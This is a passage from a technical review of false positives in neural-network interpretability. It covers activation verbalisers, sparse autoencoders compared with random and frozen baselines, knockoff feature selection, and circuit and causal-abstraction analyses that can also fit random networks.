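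To separate information stored in the target model from information stored in the verbaliser, the researchers trained target models on biographies of invented people and tested the verbalisers on questions about those people. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by the names, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes when the names and answers were invented, although the target model had learned the facts.

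They also reversed the arrangement, training the verbaliser but not the target on invented facts. This is a negative control, because the target's activations cannot contain facts it was never trained on. Patchscopes was still right 37% of the time on average, and LIT 27%. When both models had been trained on the facts, the averages were 35% and 24%, so training the target made no visible difference. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbaliser would have scored zero in the reversed test, but this is slightly too strict, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers and a verbaliser that had learned them could sometimes guess correctly. Patchscopes also gets one attempt per verbaliser layer, which makes lucky guesses more likely.

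These tests used models with about eight billion parameters and mostly question-answering tasks, so other verbalisers may do better. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests one on analogies. It combines activations from three words and checks whether the description names the fourth word that completes the analogy. At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of descriptions named that word. The study also compares descriptions that mention the input words with those that do not, and concludes that the verbaliser did not reach the answer by naming an input word and then drifting to a related one. But this control would not detect a verbaliser that recovered the three words and completed the analogy itself without mentioning them.

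## Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Unlike a probe, which looks for a property the researcher has labelled in advance, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds its own features, so there are no labels to shuffle. Researchers can instead randomise the network that produces the activations, or hold part of the SAE at random values. SAEs from both kinds of control have scored close to ordinary SAEs on several standard measures.

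### Training and scoring an SAE

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature values f, most of which are zero. Its decoder stores one direction per feature and rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors, and the second pushes feature values towards zero. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values. BatchTopK applies the same limit on average across a batch of vectors, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

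Two common scores follow from this design. Sparsity is the average number of features active at once. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − mean of x‖²

Neither score measures whether the features mean anything to a person. Because an SAE can have tens of thousands of features, researchers usually check this with an automated interpretability score. A language model reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "words expressing kindness". A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in new passages. In the "detection" version, the judge picks out the passages that activate the feature. In the "fuzzing" version, it decides whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate it.

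A high score means a short description predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't show that the network learned the feature or uses it.

### The same scores on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on the language model's training. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and token embeddings (tokens are words or parts of words).

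| Version | Weights above the embeddings | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Initial | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Learned |
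| Control | Learned | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

In the control, the activations no longer carry information about the text, so no description should predict them, and interpretability scores were near chance. For the largest network, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping fuzzing results. Explained variance also differed much less between these versions than between any of them and the control. For the smallest networks, the randomised versions had lower interpretability scores than the trained ones, but this gap narrowed with network size.

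Researchers often score an SAE by replacing a network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the network predicts the next word. This score can't be used to compare a trained network with a random one, because the random network predicts very badly with or without the replacement.

The features did differ between the initial and trained networks. In the initial version of the largest network, one feature was active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes, so it tracked the token regardless of its meaning. In the trained network, one feature was most active on "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority", so it may have depended on context.

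Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens:

entropy = −Σ p(token) × log₂ p(token)

Here p(token) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on that token. A feature active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, while in the randomised networks it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

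They propose entropy as a rough indicator of how abstract a feature is. Entropy alone is misleading, because the control, whose features mean nothing, had consistently high entropy. It is more useful alongside the interpretability score. Some high-entropy features of the trained network, which were active on many different tokens, still matched their descriptions, whereas in the randomised networks descriptions generally became less accurate as entropy rose.

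The study covers one family of networks and scored only 100 features per SAE. It also cites two contrary results. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from a trained chess network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because useful chess concepts need not be rare, whereas concepts in language usually are.

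*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and also found that detection scores could be high on a random network, but the random network's features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start. Reproducibility may therefore help distinguish trained networks from random ones when interpretability scores do not. The difference is a matter of degree, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same real activations from different starts also share only about 30% of their features.

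### Why random layers keep interpretable features

The likeliest explanation starts with the text. Each position in a passage contains one token out of tens of thousands, so the input is already sparse. The embedding gives each token its own vector, even if that vector is random. More generally, suppose that an activation x is a sum of a few active features plus noise:

x = Dz + e

Here z lists the feature values, most of them zero, the columns of D are the features' directions, and e is the noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

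Wx = (WD)z + We

After this random layer, the directions are the columns of WD, but the feature values z are the same, so an SAE could find the same sparse features as before the layer.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so the argument is only approximate. In simulations by Heap and colleagues, activations still looked sparse after passing through a small random network with a nonlinear step. Even unstructured Gaussian noise became easier to reconstruct from a few features after passing through such a network, so random layers may create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in the Pythia networks. The control indicates that interpretable features require consistent token embeddings, but the embeddings needn't be learned, because randomising them along with the rest of the network left the scores similar.

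A feature such as "trainers" can therefore accurately reflect a property of the text, and would be a false positive only if a researcher presented it as something the network had learned to compute. Finding the same kind of feature in a trained network is weak evidence of learned computation, as with the sentiment probes on BERT. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores fail to show that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more.

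### Known features and frozen dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the SAE without altering the network. They began with a positive control, synthetic data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic setting, a few features were common and most were rare. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a fourth design, Matryoshka, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common.

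The two scores can diverge because common features account for much of the variance, so an SAE that learns only those features can still rebuild most activations fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that recovering the true directions from sparse sums is hard in general, and that under weak assumptions the directions are not identifiable.

The features in this simulation were independent of one another, unlike those in real text. On SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came out ahead. With the looser of two sparsity settings, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest learned direction was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the others. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

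On real activations, the true features are unknown. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines that keep part of the SAE random:

- The **frozen decoder** fixes every feature's direction at its random starting value and trains the encoder.
- The **soft-frozen decoder** lets each direction move during training, but only while its cosine similarity with its starting value is at least 0.8.
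- The **frozen encoder** fixes the random projections that determine when features are active, and trains the decoder.

They trained these on activations from two layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. Besides explained variance and interpretability, they measured performance on sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession, and tests how accurately it identifies new examples. Causal editing changes feature values to alter one fact about a subject while leaving others intact. For example, the edited network should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

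The abstract reports that the baselines matched trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The sparse probing and causal editing figures come from the detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
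| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The abstract takes its probing score from the frozen decoder, which did much worse at causal editing, and its editing score from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. The soft-frozen decoder also had an average interpretability score of 0.88, close to the trained SAE's 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability (guessing would give 0.5).

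The sparse probing result is the most damaging. Guessing gives 0.5, so the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that having tens of thousands of features can alone inflate this score, because some will match any concept by chance. This resembles the multiple testing problem in the salmon study, since the score comes only from the best-matching feature.

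The causal editing score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first test and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and was at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. On layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52. Only layer 12 leaves much room for SAEs to differ, and there the frozen decoder improved on 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE.

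Korznikov and colleagues ran each configuration with three random seeds and tested whether the trained SAE was significantly better than the random baseline. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in sparse probing and 20 of 30 in causal editing. A comparison with three seeds per group can easily miss a real difference, so the non-significant results do not show that the SAEs are equally good.

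### Is the soft-frozen decoder a null?

The soft-frozen decoder matters most to the paper's argument because it comes closest to the trained SAE on interpretability and causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions remain essentially random because each can move only within a narrow cone around its starting direction. They calculate that the probability that any of the 73,728 cones contains a given feature's true direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵.

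The calculation rules out a close match but allows a partial one. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can be written as

0.8 × start + 0.6 × new direction

because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The new direction can be anything perpendicular to the start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random start is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore turn the decoder direction towards the feature until their similarity is about 0.6. Without training, even the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09.

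Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The next table adds the highest similarity to a perpendicular feature that each limit allows, and a frozen decoder with the same kind of random start. (The frozen decoder in the previous table drew its directions from a distribution fitted to real activations.)

| Minimum similarity to the start | Highest similarity to a new feature | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
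|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

They conclude that probing and causal editing hardly depend on the limit. That is true for limits between 0.80 and 0.95, but the last row shows otherwise for causal editing. Allowing a similarity of just 0.31 to a new feature recovers three quarters of the gap between the frozen and fully trained SAEs, so the small movements that the soft-frozen decoder permits appear to account for most of the benefit of training the decoder. In probing, the fully frozen decoder did at least as well as the soft-frozen ones.

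The soft-frozen decoder is therefore more a restricted SAE than a null. Its results show that an SAE can score well on interpretability and causal editing without decoder directions that accurately match any feature, but not that it can do so without learning anything. Even the fully frozen decoder is null only in its directions, since its encoder learns from the activations of a trained network.

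*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) provides further evidence from ablation tests, which switch off one feature and measure how much the network's output changes. A trained SAE beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1 but a soft-frozen one by only 1.2, and the result depended on how tightly the baseline was frozen. One would expect this if the soft-frozen SAE had learned much of what the trained one had.

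Noël also found a problem with comparing SAEs this way. Researchers usually measure a feature's effect at the token where it is most active, which can differ between SAEs. Among six SAEs with the same random start and slightly different training, a feature was most active at the same token in two SAEs only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% by chance. A difference between a trained SAE and its baseline may therefore come from measuring them at different places in the text. Measuring every SAE at the same tokens removed nearly all of the disagreement about individual features.

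A more demanding task can also distinguish trained SAEs from fully frozen ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites a test by Makelov and colleagues in which a network must identify who received something in a sentence with two names. When researchers tried to control the network's answer by editing a few features, a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained SAEs. This counts against the broad reading that no available test can tell them apart.

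Sparse probing repeatedly gives the opposite result. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary of 16,000 concepts from a language model's unembedding matrix, the weights that turn its final activations into word predictions, without training an SAE or running any text through the model. At three of the four layers tested, this dictionary matched trained SAEs when the probe could use 50 features, so training an SAE added little to the score there. Because the unembedding matrix is itself a product of training, the dictionary isn't a random baseline, and the result doesn't show that training the network added little.

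Korznikov and colleagues state the conclusion of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract of the latest version, they write that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", but in its conclusion they describe the findings as a criticism of evaluation methods and not a verdict on SAEs. In the abstract in the ICML 2026 listing, they claim only that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence from real networks supports this narrower claim better. For new SAE designs, they recommend training all three baselines on the same data and reporting the gap for each metric separately, which avoids a single verdict based on whichever baseline did best.

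### Knockoff features

Frozen baselines evaluate a whole dictionary. A researcher may instead want to know which individual features are related to an outcome, such as whether a film review is positive. With thousands of features, this requires a correction for multiple tests, and correlations between features complicate the usual ones. The knockoff method, developed by Barber, Candès and others, gives every feature its own negative control:

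1. Build a fake copy, or knockoff, of each feature. The copies must have the same correlations with one another as the originals do, and each copy must have the same correlations with the other originals as its own original does. More precisely, swapping any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of the whole set unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from the originals and copies together.
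3. For each feature, calculate W = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|.
4. Select the features whose W is at least as high as a threshold t, which depends on the target false discovery rate.

Suppose features A and B each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The copy of A must also have a correlation of 0.6 with B and with the copy of B. It should resemble A as little as possible, because an original can hardly score higher than an identical copy. If both features have the same correlation with their copies, that correlation can be no lower than 0.2. The researcher builds the copies without looking at the outcome, so they contain no information about it beyond what the originals provide.

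If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the model has no reason to prefer it to its copy, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W at or above t. The threshold is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the target false discovery rate.

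In an invented example, twelve features have W values of 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.6, and q is 0.2. At t = 0.8, seven features reach the threshold and none is at or below −0.8, so the ratio is 1/7 = 0.14. At t = 0.5, eight reach it but one is below −0.5, so the ratio is 2/8 = 0.25, which exceeds q. Every lower threshold also gives a ratio above q, so the method selects seven features. Because of the added 1, a q of 0.1 requires at least ten selected features, and the method would select none of these twelve.

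### What the knockoff guarantee covers

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE for Pythia-70M. The study tested the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768. The outcome was whether each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. With a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the threshold for W was 0.158, and 129 features passed. By the formula, at most 11 features could have had a W of −0.158 or lower.

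The method guarantees a false discovery rate of at most 10% if its assumptions hold. This rate is an average over repeated analyses, so it does not justify the paper's suggestion that researchers can report that at most 10% of these 129 are false.

Whether a selected feature counts as a false positive depends on the null hypothesis. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (Wen, Ren and Zou, 2026) states the null hypothesis for this kind of selection, which is that a feature is independent of the outcome given all the other features. If two features are both active exactly when a review contains "terrible", each is redundant given the other, so both count as null, even though either one alone would help predict the sentiment.

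The method's main assumption is that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features, which is how it gets around Shah and Peters's theorem on conditional independence tests. In practice, researchers have to estimate the distribution, and Wen and colleagues warn that control of the false discovery rate depends heavily on how good the estimate is.

Enkhbayar used a Gaussian approximation, which fits SAE features poorly. Two of the ten highest-ranked features were nonzero on only 5% to 7% of inputs, whereas a Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero. Swapping such a feature with its copy would visibly change the data, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies, and the actual error rate could be higher or lower than 10%. Shuffling the sentiment labels and rerunning the analysis many times would be a useful check, because the method should then select at least one feature in no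 more than 10% of the runs.

Wen and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no model of the features. They train a predictor, replace one feature with a constant in half of the held-out data, and check whether the predictions are worse in that half than in the other. For a useless feature, the difference should be roughly symmetrical around zero, so a similar counting rule can set the threshold. The guarantee is approximate and holds only in large samples.

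Even a valid guarantee would apply only to the selected features. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the 512 represent noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also go unselected because it duplicates another, because its effect is small, or because its copy resembles it too closely. Enkhbayar also reports that the average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest, and treats this as evidence that the selection is genuine, but some separation is inevitable because the method selects features with a high W.

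Finally, the outcome variable was the sentence's sentiment, not the network's behaviour. Enkhbayar acknowledges that an association with sentiment does not show that a feature has a causal role in the network. Nor does it show that training the network produced the feature. Probes can predict sentiment from a BERT model with random weights, so an SAE trained on a randomly initialised Pythia might also contain features that pass the knockoff test. Repeating the analysis on randomised networks would show how many features the test selects when the network is untrained.

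## Circuits and algorithms found in random networks

Probes and sparse autoencoders do not show whether a network uses the information they find in it. To test that, researchers change some of the network's activations and measure the effect on its output. Such experiments can produce false positives even though they intervene on the network instead of only observing it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists circuits and whole algorithms among the explanations that researchers have found in random networks.

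### How researchers find a circuit

The search starts with a behaviour and a set of prompts that elicit it. In indirect object identification (IOI), a much-studied case, the network should predict "Anna" after "When Anna and Paul left the shop, Paul gave a coin to". The researcher then describes the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word separately. An edge connects two components if one reads the other's output. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and about 32,000 edges in the language model GPT-2 small.

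To test a candidate circuit, the researcher switches off the rest of the network by activation patching:

1. Run the network on the original prompt and record its prediction.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which a changed name makes a different answer correct, and store the signal on every edge.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but replace the signal on each edge outside the circuit with the stored one.

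Some researchers substitute zeros or average signals instead. Khadka scores how well the two predictions match:

faithfulness = 1 − D/D₀

where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions of the full network and the circuit. D₀ is the same divergence with every edge cut. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than an empty circuit. Automated methods such as ACDC repeatedly remove the edges that affect the prediction least.

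Each run measures only what the network predicts when these edges carry these signals. The false positive comes from concluding that the circuit is the mechanism behind the behaviour. Another part of the network might produce the behaviour equally well, and the replaced signals can put the circuit's components in a state that never occurs in normal use.

### Five tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into five hypothesis tests.

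| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the test |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full network on 40% to 60% of prompts | Does not reject it |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the network's scores are unrelated to those of the full network | Does not reject it |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing a useless one in over 90% of comparisons | Does not reject it for any edge |
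| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Rejects it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Rejects it |

The minimality test needs examples of useless edges, but nobody knows which edges are useless. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path to the circuit as a negative control. They assume that the circuit doesn't need this path and measure the effect of removing one of the edges that the path added.

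The first three tests are easy to pass with few prompts because their null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a faulty circuit. The last two tests require evidence in the circuit's favor. With 100 random circuits and a significance level of 0.05, the circuit must beat at least 96 of them.

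The team tested six circuits. Two were positive controls, from small networks that researchers had compiled from a known program. The other four were the IOI, induction, docstring and greater-than circuits, which came from trained networks. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, the docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes an event's end date with a later year.

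| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test are the only ones from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from toy networks. Some of the failures were large. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

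### Random circuits of the same size

The sufficiency test compares a circuit with random ones, so its result depends on how large the random circuits are. A circuit that contains every edge is perfectly faithful, while a very small random one is unlikely to be faithful. As with random causal graphs, a fair baseline has the same number of edges as the candidate.

In a recent example, Khadka trained a program to prune GPT-2 small for twelve behaviours, then applied it without further training to seven new ones. The circuit for one kind of syllogism had 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of 0.83, and the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had 628 edges and a faithfulness of 0.997. Random subgraphs of the same size scored 0.00 for all seven behaviours, so the number of edges alone does not explain the results.

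The strength of a random-subgraph control depends on how the researcher draws the subgraph. If the researcher picks edges one at a time, the subgraph will contain few complete routes from input to output, so almost any real circuit would do better. Shi and colleagues make the comparison stricter by building their random circuits from complete routes.

Khadka also reports that the circuits contained most of the components earlier researchers had identified, including all five for the syllogism. This overlap needs a random baseline too, because a random subgraph with 1,175 edges would probably touch nearly all of the network's 144 heads and so include most of the published components by chance.

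Shi and colleagues varied the size of their random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. The stronger result for IOI and greater-than partly reflects how many edges a random circuit would have to include. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, count 24 edges in the docstring circuit and 235 in the greater-than circuit. If edges were drawn independently, a random 90% of the network would contain all 24 about 8% of the time (0.9^24), and all 235 practically never. Drawing whole routes changes these figures, but a random circuit is still unlikely to include every edge of a large circuit.

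In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the network. The docstring circuit failed the test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the network. When the researchers replaced the removed signals with signals from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire network. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. The damage is therefore not a simple measure of how much of the mechanism has been removed.

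### Two pathways for one behaviour

Even a perfect score may not identify the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is Y = A or B, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every component outside it to 0:

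- With {A}, B is 0, so Y = A = X.
- With {B}, A is 0, so Y = B = X.
- With {A, B}, nothing is disabled, so Y = X.
- With the empty circuit, Y is always 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1.

The first three circuits are equally faithful. A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B}, even though the network uses both components. {A} and {B} remain tied, and no rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

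Forcing a component to a fixed value does separate the candidates. The table shows the network's actual output and what each circuit predicts.

| Forced value | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| B = 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| A = 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| B = 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

The circuit {B} leaves out A, so it predicts that forcing A to 1 has no effect, which is wrong when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, and only {A, B} predicts every row correctly.

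The last two rows show how disabling one component at a time can mislead. Disabling only A or only B leaves the output the same because the other component takes over, so each looks irrelevant. Researchers have observed this kind of compensation in language models and call it the hydra effect.

Adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit exactly. In this example, however, the two pathways are known in advance. In a large network, a redundant pathway may operate only in some contexts, and researchers may not know which intervention would reveal it.

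### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured the problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 536 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

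The second approach starts from an algorithm and looks for the neurons that carry it out. One algorithm for XOR computes g = (a or b) and h = not (a and b), then outputs (g and h). To check whether certain neurons hold g, the researcher performs an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on one input, such as (0, 1), and store the activations of those neurons. In the algorithm, g is 1.
2. Run the network on another input, such as (0, 0), but overwrite those neurons with the stored values.
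3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Its own h for (0, 0) is 1, and the imported g is also 1, so it outputs 1.
4. Check whether the network also outputs 1.

The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Forcing A to 1 in the two-pathway example is one such swap, since A is 1 whenever X is 1.

Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found 159 mappings onto the network's neurons with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. Perfect IIA was therefore not enough to identify which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

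The number of explanations grew with network size. As the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

Some of these explanations differ very little. If a circuit computes XOR perfectly, adding an edge with no effect produces another perfect circuit, and Méloux and colleagues count the two as incompatible. The totals therefore overstate how much the explanations differ. The two algorithms avoid this objection because they have different intermediate steps. The researchers also found that preferring sparse circuits still left more than one explanation.

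A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones was too big to search completely, but its last layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches with both approaches also found many incompatible explanations in random networks. Finding an explanation that fits a trained network is therefore not evidence that training put it there.

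### Matching any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues matched each intermediate value to particular neurons. In larger networks, a value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first transform the activations with an alignment map, swap some of the transformed values, and then reverse the transformation. The map is usually linear, as in distributed alignment search, which finds suitable directions in the activations through training. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory behind this approach as a foundation for interpretability.

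The definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these are:

- **Input-injectivity:** different inputs produce different activations in the hidden layers.
- **Output-surjectivity:** for every possible output, some activation of the layer produces it.

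Their formal definition also requires the network and the algorithm to give the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

The two assumptions suggest how a perfect match can arise without a shared mechanism. If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's intermediate values itself. After a swap, the map can return an activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires, because such an activation exists. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as a large probe can learn a task that the network never learned.

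The experiments confirmed that this can happen in practice. On the IOI task, nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised language models. They also matched an IOI algorithm to the smallest models in the Pythia family, which cannot do the task even after training. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of objects, nonlinear maps achieved an IIA of over 80% on random networks. With these maps, the first layer was no longer the easiest to match to the algorithm, as it had been in earlier work.

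Sutter and colleagues note that restricting the maps, for example to linear ones, avoids the problem. A linear map can fail to match an algorithm, so a high IIA becomes informative again. But this relies on the network encoding the relevant values linearly, and they cite evidence that some concepts are encoded nonlinearly. A failed linear match could therefore mean that the algorithm is absent or that the map is too simple. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

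Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues assigned values to individual neurons, which is stricter than allowing any linear map, and still found 159 perfect mappings.

Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect IIA as training progressed. The complexity of the required map may therefore distinguish trained from random networks when IIA does not, just as Voita and Titov's code length separated them more clearly than probe accuracy did.

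### Does faithfulness favour the better circuit?

A researcher who cannot find a unique circuit might still use faithfulness to choose the better of two. Geng and colleagues tested this by swapping some components of published circuits for others and comparing pairs of altered circuits of equal size. They ranked each pair by faithfulness, measured by KL divergence, and by how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full network on new prompts. They counted a pair as misranked if faithfulness favoured the circuit that agreed with the full network less often.

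The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs, then the average difference in agreement within those pairs, in percentage points. The columns show what replaced the signals outside the circuit when the researchers measured faithfulness.

| Task | Signals from another prompt | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 (2.8) | 24.7 (6.3) | 19.5 (15.0) |
| Greater-than | 4.4 (1.2) | 6.2 (1.1) | 53.4 (25.5) |
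| Docstring | 5.6 (1.5) | 12.7 (3.6) | 18.6 (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8 (4.0) | 20.2 (15.7) | 33.8 (25.5) |

When the rest of the network was disabled by replacing its signals with those from another prompt, faithfulness misranked far fewer pairs of circuits than the roughly half expected by chance, and its mistakes were usually small. When the signals were replaced with zeros, faithfulness did no better than chance on the greater-than task. The method used to disable the rest of the network can therefore determine which circuit looks better.

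Faithfulness did worse on circuits from four automated discovery methods. With signals from another prompt, it misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of these pairs, depending on the method. These methods search for circuits with high faithfulness, so a better search cannot correct the mistakes.

Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the replaced signals, which change the conditions under which the circuit operates. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 misranked pairs, the ranking became correct in 96. This supports their explanation, but they selected the pairs, so the result does not show how often replaced signals cause the problem.

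Their standard of comparison has a similar weakness. They measured agreement with the full network while replacing signals from outside the circuit with those from another prompt, which may partly explain why faithfulness measured in the same way did best. Some disagreement between the two measures is also inevitable, because agreement counts only the final answer, and a circuit can match more answers while reproducing the probabilities less well.

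### Different inputs, different circuits

If several circuits can explain one behaviour, two different circuits may still reflect the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a task in which the network copies a token from earlier in the prompt. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control that sampled tokens according to their frequency. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

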